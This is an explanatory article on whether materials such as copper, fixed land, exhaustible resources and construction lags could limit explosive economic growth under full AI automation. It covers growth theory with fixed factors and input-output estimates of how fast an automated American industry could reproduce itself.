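# Materials, land and construction speed as limits on rapid economic growth

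## What could limit the growth of physical output

Physical output is the quantity of goods that an economy makes and builds in a year, such as steel, copper wire, machines, power stations and houses. World economic output, adjusted for inflation, grows by about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that rate could rise tenfold if machines could do all human work. That would depend partly on AI and robotics, and partly on things that change more slowly, such as mines, refineries, building sites and land.

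Explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year or more, the threshold that Davidson (2021) used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. A quantity growing at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. Over ten years, 3% growth increases output by about a third, while 30% growth multiplies it almost fourteenfold.

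Definitions of rapid growth differ. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require world output to be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count. Clancy and Besiroglu (2023), in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between an economist and an AI researcher, set the threshold at ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. The duration matters a good deal for mines and factories, because their owners can get through one extraordinary year by running existing plant harder but cannot do so for ten years.

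The nearest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China's catch-up growth, which ran at around 10% a year for long periods and peaked at around 15%. Davidson still takes 30% annual growth seriously because world growth has accelerated before, from about 0.03% to 0.3% a year over thousands of years, and then from 0.3% to 3% in a few hundred.

Growth in the money value of output can also differ from growth in its physical quantity. When a good becomes very cheap, its share of gross domestic product (GDP) can fall even as production rises sharply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of American farming, which became far more productive but shrank to less than 1% of GDP. An economy might double its stock of machinery every year or two while its official growth rate was much lower.

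### Why automation moves attention to physical inputs

Machines have always needed people to run them, and the number of workers can't be increased at will the way the number of machines can. A second factory is worth little if nobody is free to staff it, so investors add little new capacity. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

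Full automation would remove that difference. Machines could then do every task needed to produce goods, including building more machines. Factories could make the robots and computer chips that replace human workers, just as they make other capital goods (equipment used to produce things). More output would allow more investment, which would add both machines and the labor to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an industrial base to keep growing through many doublings, until natural resources become scarce.

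Binder's argument assumes full automation, and Clancy points out that capable robots are not guaranteed. But the argument still works if automation is slightly incomplete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short again.

Once robots can supply the labour, physical output is limited by whichever other inputs do not expand as fast as the robot workforce. Building the robots would account for only a small part of the demand for materials. According to S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens as the Race for AI* (2026), a billion humanoid robots in operation by 2040 would need about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year, some 6% of present demand. The factories, power lines and mines that the robots went on to build would need more.

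### Stocks, capacity, time and fixed factors

Physical limits come in four kinds, which behave differently as an economy grows:

- A finite stock shrinks with use, as copper ore does when miners dig it up.
- A capacity limit comes from plant that somebody must build first: the world's smelters can treat only so much ore a year.
- A time limit comes from steps that money does little to shorten, such as commissioning a new plant, when engineers start it up in stages and correct its faults.
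- A fixed factor is an input that no investment can increase, such as land.

A large stock of a material does not guarantee a large throughput, which is the amount mined, refined, manufactured or built per year. The regional figures in S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) add up to nearly 130 years of copper at the 2025 rate of mining, counting both the reserves that companies can mine profitably now and the resources they might mine later. Yet the same study projects a serious shortage by 2040 because copper will not be mined fast enough to meet demand.

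Growth also uses up the stock sooner. Copper that would last 130 years at the current rate of mining would last a little over fifty if mining grew by 3% a year, and about fourteen if it grew by 30%. These figures are not forecasts, since exploration adds to the stock and recycling makes it last longer, but they show why a stock that looks ample today may matter to a fast-growing economy.

Industry can remove its own capacity limits by building more plant, but only as fast as its existing equipment allows. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* starts from the fact that the American economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, to switch immediately to rapid growth. Machine tools have to make more machine tools before they can make much else.

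### From ore to installed cable

Copper passes through several industries between the deposit and the wiring of a new factory. Miners blast and haul rock that contains a little copper, usually combined with sulfur. A concentrator grinds the rock and separates the copper minerals from the waste, leaving a powder called concentrate. A smelter melts the concentrate, removes most of the sulfur and iron, and casts the metal into slabs called anodes. At the refinery, an electric current carries copper from the anodes through an acid bath and deposits it, almost pure, as cathodes. The US Geological Survey's *Copper Statistics and Information* also describes a shorter route for oxidized ores, which uses acid to leach copper from the rock and needs no smelter.

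Copper cathode needs more processing before an electrician can use it. A mill turns it into rod, and a cable maker draws the rod into wire, twists the strands together and covers them with insulation. The factory that will use the cable also has to be built, which requires a site, a foundation and a connection to the grid. The factory's copper, steel and concrete add nothing to output until a crew has installed the cable and tested the circuit, and engineers have commissioned the machines.

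The supply chain also crosses borders. Chile and Peru together account for nearly half of world exports of copper ore and concentrate, according to UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update* (2025). S&P Global reports that China has roughly 40% of smelting capacity and takes 66% of concentrate imports.

Over any long period, scrap aside, copper cable output cannot exceed what the stage with the least capacity can support. If mining doubled and smelting did not, unsold concentrate would pile up. The stages also depend on each other in a loop, because mines and smelters run on motors and power lines that contain copper. A company that wants more cable may therefore have to wait for ore, a smelter, a transformer or a building permit, and an average figure for the copper industry will not show which.

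### Caps, delays and higher costs

A limit can cap output at some level, make the same output arrive later, or leave the output possible but require more labour, energy or equipment for each unit. Much of the disagreement about physical limits comes from confusing these three effects.

The Earth is finite, so physical output must have some limit. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and ask whether the economy would reach it soon enough to matter. They roughly estimate that there is enough buildable land left for output to grow about a hundredfold. An economy growing explosively, at 30% a year, would take between 17 and 18 years to reach that limit. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu sets a demanding test for whether a single material could be a bottleneck: it must be vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and impossible to supply in roughly ten times the quantity, even with great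 effort. Clancy replies that no single bottleneck has to meet this test, because raw materials may hold up one industry, regulation another and waiting time a third, and their combined effect limits growth.

A delay that happens once, such as a few years spent adapting factories to robots, only postpones growth, while a delay that recurs with every new generation of factories lowers the growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them work on making copies. The stock of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year, which is just fast enough to count as explosive. By the same arithmetic, if copying took four years, growth would be about 15% a year, even with no shortage of inputs.

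The average new copper mine takes 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global. An economy growing at 30% a year would become more than eighty times larger in that time. Unless new mines opened much faster than they do now, copper for the early years of such a boom would have to come from existing mines, known deposits and scrap.

Higher cost is the mildest of the three effects while the material accounts for little of total spending. Mining makes up about 1% of output in Binder's figures, so tripling its cost would add a burden of about 2% of output, which would hardly slow a boom. This holds only while more spending brings more metal. If a material can't be obtained, production can stop even when the material is cheap and a tiny share of the economy.

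The effect of a single limit can also change. Poorer ore first raises the cost of copper. It also causes delay if using it requires new mines and concentrators. It would become a cap only if no amount of effort could yield more copper and no other material could replace copper.

### The main positions

The most pessimistic view is that depletion will end growth. This view comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a computer study published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The historian Ian Morris has made the milder argument that the world cannot produce thirty times today's GDP with resources "of the kind that we are currently using", so growth on that scale implies profound changes in technology. Ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would reach that level in about a century, while explosive growth would reach it in thirteen years.

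Many mining and energy analysts worry more about the pace of projects and supply chains than about how much is in the ground. S&P Global expects copper demand to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, and supply to fall 10 million tonnes short unless investment increases. That rise in demand is less than 3% a year. If copper use kept pace with an economy growing at 30% a year, it would pass 42 million tonnes in about eighteen months. The projected shortfall is based on roughly the projects now in view, rather than the most the industry could produce. BHP, Rio Tinto and other mining companies, which stand to gain from quicker permits, supported the study, though S&P Global describes the analysis as its own.

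Growth economists tend to ask how much of the economy's income goes to a fixed factor such as land, and how easily other inputs can replace it. A factor with a small share and good substitutes slows growth a little, while one with no substitute can limit output even when other inputs are plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu, who take this approach, think it unlikely that land, energy or capital would block explosive growth, but they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

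The boldest claim is that automated industry could double its physical output in about a year with today's production methods. Binder derives this figure from American industrial data. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first in Binder's series, describes it as in line with a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar.

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond doubts that growth could stay at 30%, mostly for reasons unrelated to ore or land. Hammond argues that adding machines and AI workers brings diminishing returns, that people can only consume so much, and that present institutions would not survive the pace. Hammond considers China's fast growth weak evidence that such a rate could last, because China started from a low base and could copy richer countries. Hammond does expect AI to speed growth up, perhaps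 dramatically, but for a limited time. The argument about consumption is stronger against growth in GDP than against growth in machinery, since competing governments and companies might keep building even if households didn't want more. The argument about diminishing returns applies to both, because extra machines and AI workers add less output when other inputs, such as land, are fixed.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded much of the writing on explosive growth, both sceptical and hopeful. It has employed Davidson, Clancy and Binder, and it helped to fund Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

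### Kinds of evidence

No one has observed an economy growing at 30% a year, so all the evidence on the physical limits to such growth is indirect. Researchers use growth theory to work out what follows if some input stays fixed. They use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast an automated economy could reproduce its own equipment. Both methods describe what is possible under stated assumptions. Broad industry categories can also hide a narrow bottleneck. In the discussion under the first part of the series, Binder concedes that a shortage of chip-making capacity might go unnoticed because the data include chip-making in a larger sector.

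Production statistics and project records cover work done by human crews, at ordinary prices and without much urgency, so they may not show how fast output could grow. If copper output has grown slowly, that may be because mining is hard to speed up or because buyers did not want more copper. Wartime building programmes and other crash efforts are better evidence of how fast people can build when they hurry, although their planners could often convert existing factories. The equipment shortages of the 2020s show which parts of the supply chain run short first when demand jumps, but the first two years of a shortage do not show how much capacity suppliers will have added by the tenth.

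Geological surveys and land accounts measure how much material and land there is, but provide little information about how quickly anyone could use it. Past cases of substitution and recycling show how far users can do without a scarce material, given time and a high enough price. Today's autonomous mines and factories are the most direct evidence of what happens when machines replace workers, but people still build and repair them.

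Estimates also differ because they assume different starting points. An economy that already has the right machines could grow much faster than one that must first convert from making cars and restaurant meals. Binder's one-year doubling time applies to an economy that has already converted. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years if the economy starts with today's equipment.

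## Growth theory with fixed land and exhaustible resources

For more than two hundred years economists have studied inputs in fixed supply, mostly farmland. Their central idea is diminishing returns, which means that when one input stays fixed, each addition of the others raises output by less than the previous addition did. For example, a second team of workers on the same field adds less wheat to the harvest than the first. In an automated economy, the same would apply to adding factories and robots to a fixed supply of land of every kind.

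### Ricardo and Malthus

David Ricardo explained in 1817 how a fixed input acquires a price. Suppose three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (an old measure of volume) for the same labour and equipment. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. When a growing population forces farmers onto the second grade, a tenant will pay up to 10 quarters a year for the best land. When farmers also need the third grade, a tenant will pay up to 20. Ricardo called this payment rent. It rises as farmers apply more labour and equipment to the land, so the share of income that goes to landowners is a rough gauge of how tightly land limits production.

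Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that, because land is limited, better farming raises living standards only temporarily. The population grows in response, and the extra people push output per person back down to where it started. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, find that this describes England well until about 1800. Real wages there had no trend between 1264 and 1800, although techniques improved. In the century from 1410, when plague had left the population about a third below its trend, real wages were more than 50% above normal. Land rents fell with the population and rose again as it recovered.

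Hansen and Prescott explain the escape from this pattern with a model that has two ways to make the same good. One resembles a family farm, and 30% of its income goes to land. The other resembles a factory and needs only labour and capital. At first, factories can't make a profit at the going wage and interest rate. Productivity rises in both methods, and once factories become profitable, workers and capital move into them. In the simulation, the farm method's share of labour and capital takes three 35-year generations to fall below 1%. Growth then no longer depends on land, even though land is no more abundant. The value of American farmland fell similarly relative to annual GDP, from 88% in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

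The history shows that an economy can keep growing despite a scarce input by shifting to methods that use little of it. It doesn't show that the economy can do so indefinitely, because the model's factories use no land. That simplification is reasonable while factories cover a tiny part of a country, but it might not be with a thousand times as many factories, mines and power stations.

### Full automation with fixed land

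The simplest model of an automated economy puts land back in and takes labour out, since robots are a kind of capital. Output is

Y = A K^(1−b) T^b

where K is capital, T is the fixed amount of land, A is the level of technology and b is land's share of income. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and its special property is that land's share stays at b however much capital there is. Dividing by K gives output per unit of capital:

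Y/K = A (T/K)^b

If owners reinvest a constant fraction of output and machines don't wear out, the growth rate of capital is proportional to the ratio of output to capital. Each addition to capital lowers this ratio a little, so growth slows.

With a land share of 5%, a tenfold rise in capital cuts its growth rate to 89% of the original, and a thousandfold rise cuts it to 71%. With a share of 20%, the figures are 63% and 25%. Capital that starts out growing at 30% a year would take 26 years to grow a thousandfold if land didn't matter, 31 years with a land share of 5%, and 57 years with a share of 20%. Growth never stops in this model, but it falls below the threshold for explosive growth unless it starts well above that threshold. To still be growing at 30% a year after a thousandfold expansion, capital would have to start at about 45% a year in the 5% case and at more than 180% in the 20%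 case.

Improving technology works against the slowdown. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, show that growth in such an economy settles at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share. If technology improved by 1% a year and land's share were 5%, output would grow by 20% a year in the long run. Today's economy, where labour is the input that investment can't increase, would grow by about 1.5% a year with the same progress. Even a small fixed factor keeps long-run growth at a constant rate, whereas without one, steady technological progress would make the growth rate keep rising.

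### When land is hard to replace

These results depend on how easily capital can stand in for land. The elasticity of substitution measures this. If land becomes 1% dearer relative to capital, it is the percentage by which producers increase the capital they use per hectare. Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. The more general formula is

Y = A [(1−b) K^r + b T^r]^(1/r)

where r = (s−1)/s, s is the elasticity, b is now land's share at the start, and K and T are multiples of their present levels. When s is below 1, r is negative, so K^r shrinks towards zero as capital grows. Output then approaches A b^(1/r) T, a ceiling that no further investment can raise. Land's share of income rises towards 100% on the way, as Trammell and Korinek also note.

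The table compares the two cases with constant technology, a constant saving rate, no depreciation and capital initially growing at 30% a year.

| Land's share at the start | Elasticity | Growth rate left after 10× capital | Growth rate left after 1,000× capital | Years to reach 1,000× capital | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 89% | 71% | 31 | None |
| 20% | 1 | 63% | 25% | 57 | None |
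| 5% | 0.5 | 69% | 2% | about 215 | 20× today's |
| 20% | 0.5 | 36% | 0.5% | about 780 | 5× today's |

Halving the elasticity of substitution between land and capital lowers the ceiling on output far more than quadrupling land's share does. With a 5% share, the ceiling is about 1,100 times today's output at an elasticity of 0.7, but less than three times at 0.25. So even if land and capital are complements, the economy could hit the limit within a few years or not approach it for decades, depending on the elasticity.

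Technology can raise the limit that fixed land puts on output, for example by allowing more floors on each plot or more food per hectare. An economy close to that limit would then grow roughly as fast as new technology raised output per hectare. If output per hectare doubled every ten years, the economy would grow by about 7% a year, which is fast by historical standards but far from explosive.

### What land and resources earn now

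Estimates of land's share of GDP depend heavily on which land they include. In *The Marginal Product of Capital*, Caselli and Feyrer (2006) used World Bank figures for national wealth and assumed that all forms of wealth earn the same return, so that land's share of capital income equals its share of total wealth. This gives land about 8% of US GDP, which is close to an earlier estimate built up from separate sectors that put land's share at about 20% of output in farming and 6% in the rest of the economy.

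The urban land figure is the least reliable of these, because the World Bank had no good data on its value and assumed it was 24% of the value of buildings, machines and other produced capital. On that assumption, urban land averaged 16.5% of total wealth in the countries Caselli and Feyrer studied, weighted by each country's capital, compared with 3.2% for cropland and 7% for minerals and fuels underground. Goldsmith's estimates for 1978, which Caselli and Feyrer use as a check, put land at 12–27% of total capital in most of the countries covered, but at 51% in crowded Japan.

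Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of world income, and about 3% in recent years. They count underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not urban land, which is the kind that factories and cities mostly occupy. Trammell and Korinek cite this estimate when they call a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, and they use a 5% land share in their growth calculation. With Caselli and Feyrer's 8% share, Trammell and Korinek's formula would give long-run growth of 12.5% a year instead of 20%, for the same 1% technological progress.

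The results depend on the method as well as the coverage. In *Natural resources and global misallocation*, Monge-Naranjo, Sánchez and Santaeulàlia-Llopis (2019) used the rents that resources yield instead of the stock of wealth. They found that much capital is misallocated across countries, whereas Caselli and Feyrer had found that it earns similar returns in rich and poor countries.

Eden and Kuruc also estimate the elasticity from the income share. Since 1970 the world's labour force and capital stock have grown much faster than its use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If these resources were hard to replace, their owners should have collected a growing share of income. The share has fluctuated, mostly with fossil fuels, but has shown no lasting trend. Eden and Kuruc conclude that the elasticity is close to 1.

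That is good evidence for an economy near its present size, which was enough for their question of whether a somewhat larger population would be richer or poorer per head. They say they have little confidence in statements about much larger populations. By their formula, a thousandfold expansion could sharply raise the resource share even if substitution were much easier. If the economy had half as much of its natural resources relative to labour and capital, the elasticity of substitution would have to be as low as about 0.21 for the resource share to rise from 3% to 30%. If it had a thousandth as much, an elasticity of about 0.72 would be enough.

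Fifty years of data may not be enough to distinguish an elasticity of substitution of 0.72 from one of 1. If labour and capital together had tripled relative to natural resources over that time, an elasticity of 0.72 would have raised the resource share only from 3% to about 4.5%. Swings in the oil price could easily hide a change of that size.

The record is also hard to interpret because it mixes two responses to scarcity. Producers can switch to other inputs immediately, or they can spend years inventing methods that use less of the scarce one. Eden and Kuruc cite Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, who find that resources can be very hard to replace in the short run even though their share of income stays flat in the long run, if inventors focus on saving whatever is scarce. Fitting a century of growth into a decade would depend on AI speeding up that kind of invention too. Otherwise, the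 low short-run elasticity of substitution would apply.

### Resources that run out

Unlike land, oil is used up when it is burned. Interest in exhaustible resources as a limit on growth revived after *The Limits to Growth*, and three papers published in 1974 set out the basic theory.

In the working paper *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973), Robert Solow asked whether a society with a constant population and no technological progress could keep up its consumption forever while using up a finite resource. If output is a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and the amount of the resource used each year, the society can keep output constant with less and less of the resource by adding a fixed amount of capital every year. Total resource use over all future time stays finite only if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's share. Today's economy meets this condition,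 since capital's share is several times larger.

The formula assumes that capital can replace very large amounts of the resource. With shares of 30% for capital and 5% for the resource, doubling the capital would let society make the same output with one sixty-fourth of the resource. That might be possible for a service such as heating, where insulation can replace nearly all the fuel, but no amount of machinery can make a tonne of copper cable from 16 kg of copper. Economists can fairly reply that output is measured in value, and that users want electricity delivered rather than cable, but their argument then depends on whether other materials can do copper's job.

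Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal analyzed the other possible elasticities. If the elasticity is above 1, the economy can eventually manage without the resource. If it is below 1, each tonne of the resource can support only a limited amount of output, however much capital there is. A finite stock then supports only a finite total amount of production, so output must eventually fall to zero. This is a harsher limit than fixed land, which caps output but allows it to stay level. Dasgupta and Heal also considered an invention, arriving at an unknown date, that would free the economy from the resource. For fossil fuels, solar power is an obvious candidate.

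Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, listed three forces that offset scarcity: technological change, the replacement of resources by capital, and returns to scale (larger operations producing more from each unit of input). Stiglitz found that, in the Cobb-Douglas case, consumption per person can be sustained if the rate of technological progress, divided by the resource's share of income, is at least as high as the rate of population growth. With a 5% share and a population growing by 1% a year, progress of only 0.05% a year is enough. But Groth and Schou (2002) point out that Stiglitz's model takes that progress as given. If AI did the research, progress would depend on chips and electricity, and therefore on some of the same resources.

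Metals fit these models less well than fuels do, because using copper doesn't destroy it. Eden and Kuruc treat minerals such as lithium as more like land, assuming that recycling loses very little. Eventually everything worth mining would be in products, and the total would stay roughly constant. Under that assumption, a metal limits how much equipment can exist at one time, but production need not dwindle to nothing. During a boom in which the stock of equipment doubles every two or three years, however, most of the metal for new machines has to be mined, because the available scrap comes from a time when there were far fewer machines.

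William Nordhaus used this body of theory in his 1992 paper *Lethal Model 2* to answer *Beyond the Limits*, the sequel to *The Limits to Growth*. He argued that the collapses in the books' computer models came largely from assumptions that left too little room for technological progress and substitution. He estimated that limited land, energy and minerals would slow an economy growing at ordinary speed by a few tenths of a percentage point a year. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the drag equals the fixed factor's share multiplied by the growth rate of capital, so a 5% share lowers growth by 0.15 points when capital grows by 3% a year and by 1.5 points when it grows by 30%. Even with the larger drag, growth would still be close to explosive, provided the share stayed at 5%.

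### How strong the objection is

Erdil and Besiroglu add a feedback that the fixed-land model leaves out. More output pays for more AI researchers, who improve technology, which raises output again. Using existing estimates of how much harder new ideas get to find, they calculate that growth would still accelerate as long as doubling every input that investment can increase, with technology held constant, raised output by at least about 60%. In the Cobb-Douglas model, this condition holds if the share of land and other fixed factors is below about 32%. The income share estimates above are all well below that.

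Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough forecast from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since farming began, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of the human population. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40% probability that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, though one past case is very little evidence. They settle on a probability well below 40%, partly because a rapid increase in AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if fixed inputs eventually stopped it. They accept that the acceleration might be short and end before growth reached 30% a year.

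The 32% margin is wide only if land's share stays near its present level. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, land's share would rise from 5% to 32% once capital had grown about ninefold. An economy growing at close to 30% a year would reach that point in about a decade.

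## Calculations of how fast automated industry could reproduce itself

The growth models with fixed land take the starting growth rate as an input and calculate how quickly it falls. The starting rate depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. If factories need five years to produce new factories and machines worth as much as themselves, growth will be much slower than if they need one year, however many robots are available to staff them. That time can be roughly calculated from government statistics on what industries buy and own.

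### Input-output tables and the self-reproduction rate

Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Businesses report what they buy and from whom, and statisticians combine the reports into a table of what each industry needs from the others. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of metal. Producing the ore and electricity also takes inputs, which a planner can trace through the same table. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

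The basic table covers goods that industries use up. Calculating growth also requires data on the equipment each industry must have in place, because a steelworks needs a furnace before it can make any steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This rate is called the self-reproduction rate or the von Neumann growth rate.

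Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Making one unit of steel a year requires one machine. Making one machine a year requires one machine and half a unit of steel. To produce one new machine a year, the economy therefore needs 1.5 machines, one building machines and half of one making steel. If nothing wears out and every new machine goes into production, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, a year. An economy with 90 machines would use 30 to make steel and 60 to make machines.

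If steel came to need two machines per unit, perhaps because the ore was poorer, making one new machine a year would take two existing machines, and growth would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 a year. Doubling the equipment needed for steel lowers growth by only a quarter because steelmaking originally used a third of the machines. If instead a tenth of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall from 0.67 to 0.57.

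These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate. At 0.67 a year, output almost doubles in twelve months. The 30% threshold for explosive growth corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26.

With hundreds of industries the reasoning is the same, and the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists every industry's yearly output. The table A gives the goods used up per unit of output, D the goods needed to replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment tied up. Whatever is left after current inputs and replacements goes into new capacity. Only one growth rate g allows every industry to expand in step, and it requires a particular mix of industries, like the one-third and two-thirds split between steel and machines.

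### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder's 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies this method to the American economy. It uses the 2017 tables, the latest available, for 398 industries. The figures for equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each detailed industry the average of its group. Binder also adds roads, water systems and publicly owned power companies, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Binder assumes that technology doesn't change, apart from whatever automates the work.

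The economy also has to build the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000 and assumes it works around the clock, replacing about four full-time employees. At a wage of $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, costs about $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The worker figure depends on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand.

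The result also depends on utilization, or how intensively existing factories run. Binder takes two levels from a Census Bureau survey of factories. At full production, factories run without idle machines during their existing shifts. At emergency utilization, they run around the clock as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. A third case assumes 168 hours a week with no stops, which no real factory could manage. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two.

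| Growth rate per year, with each row adding to the one above | Current utilization | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled capital costs for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

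If all output is reinvested, the economy doubles in about fourteen months at emergency utilization and in about nine months at 168 hours a week. The last row uses a standard economic rule for weighing consumption now against more consumption later, under which people reinvest roughly half of output. The doubling times are then about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

Labour costs make little difference at Binder's central prices. But if robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at emergency utilization falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before accounting for mining costs and lags. This fall of about 40% is not small, although Binder has written that a tenfold increase would not change the growth rate significantly. Growth would still be well above the explosive threshold.

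An economy growing at its maximum rate would have a very different mix of output from today's. In Binder's calculation, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from under 5% to nearly 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Making robots takes only 1.4% of output, while most of the effort goes into the buildings, machines and metal that industries need to expand.

The American rate is typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using cruder data. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American figure from that data. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

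### Mining costs and the power supply

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits, which need more equipment per tonne of metal. Binder tests the effect of this by multiplying the capital that mining needs. Growth at emergency utilization would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much capital, but it would fall to 0.23 if oil and gas extraction did.

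This calculation treats depletion only as a higher cost, so it can't show whether the metal is there or how soon a new mine could open. It also assumes that manufacturers keep using the same materials in the same proportions, which overstates the cost when they could switch to cheaper ones.

Oil is the resource Binder expects to run short, because building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, using projected 2030 costs. Before accounting for lags, the growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours is too little for a reliable supply, so the solar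 rate would be lower unless storage became cheaper.

Binder's main estimate of 0.59 a year only partly accounts for this. Doubling the capital costs of mining and fossil fuels gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year before lags, well above the rate in either electrified case. With similar lags, the electrified economies would grow at roughly 0.40 to 0.44 a year and double in 19 to 21 months.

### How delays slow growth

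Steel and concrete in a half-built factory produce nothing, and the cost of that waiting rises with the growth rate. Suppose capital K produces output aK a year, all of it reinvested, and that output takes τ years to come into service as new capital. The capital added today was then made by the smaller economy of τ years ago. If capital grows at a steady rate g, the economy of that time was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

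g = a e^(−gτ)

Since g appears on both sides, one has to find it by trial. With a = 0.8, close to Binder's rate for emergency utilization, the results are:

| Lag for all capital | Growth rate | Rise in output over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 123% | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 81% | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 46% | 22 months |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 17% | 4.3 years |

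Binder's full model gives almost the same result as this formula. With a half-year lag for both structures and equipment, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.58 a year.

Better machines raise growth less when lags are long. Doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth from 0.59 to 0.98 a year with a six-month lag, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with a ten-year lag.

The lag in the formula is shorter than construction time because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build and spending is even, the average dollar is spent six months before completion. The lag can be much shorter than the lead time, which also includes exploration, design and permits. A mine may take 17 years from discovery to production, but most of its equipment is tied up only in the last few. The earlier stages can still delay growth if nobody has started them in advance.

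In this example, delay alone would bring growth below 30% a year only if the average lag exceeded about four and a quarter years, which means construction times of more than eight years for everything. A shorter lag would be enough if the economy started from a lower rate, for example about two years at the solar rate of 0.45.

A long delay in a small part of the capital can slow growth nearly as much. Suppose 5% of capital by value takes ten years to enter service and the rest takes no time. Producers must then start that 5% ten years ahead, in the quantity a much larger economy will need. The growth rate g solves g(0.95 + 0.05e^(10g)) = 0.8, which gives about 0.34 a year, less than half the 0.8 without the delay. A two-year delay in the same 5% would lower growth only to about 0.70. An average building time can therefore be misleading if a few essential items take far longer than the rest,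 at least until producers find a way to do without them.

### Starting from today's economy

The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the steel and machine example, suppose that 80 of the 90 machines can only make steel and the other 10 can only make machines. Steel is plentiful, but at first the economy can add machines at a rate of only ten a year. If all the new machines go into machine-building, the number of machines takes 2.3 years to double. By then the economy is close to the right mix, and the next doubling takes 1.1 years.

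In the second part of the series, Binder calculated this transition for the whole American economy, simplified to 71 industries. The calculation finds the best possible path, given that current consumption and trade must continue and each industry can produce only what its equipment allows. On this path, machinery and metal production double within months, because rapid growth requires far more machinery and metal than the country makes now. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to expand, because they are already large and power stations and grids require a great deal of capital.

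Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's physical size. If new capital could enter service immediately and consumption stayed flat, utilities' output would first double after 4.3 years at current utilization, or after 2.4 years at emergency utilization, so much of the speed comes from running existing plant around the clock. With a construction lag of half a year and half of GDP invested, the first doubling at emergency utilization takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. Under the assumptions Binder considers most plausible, the first doubling takes four to five years. With a one-year lag and 30% of GDP invested, it takes 6.7 years.

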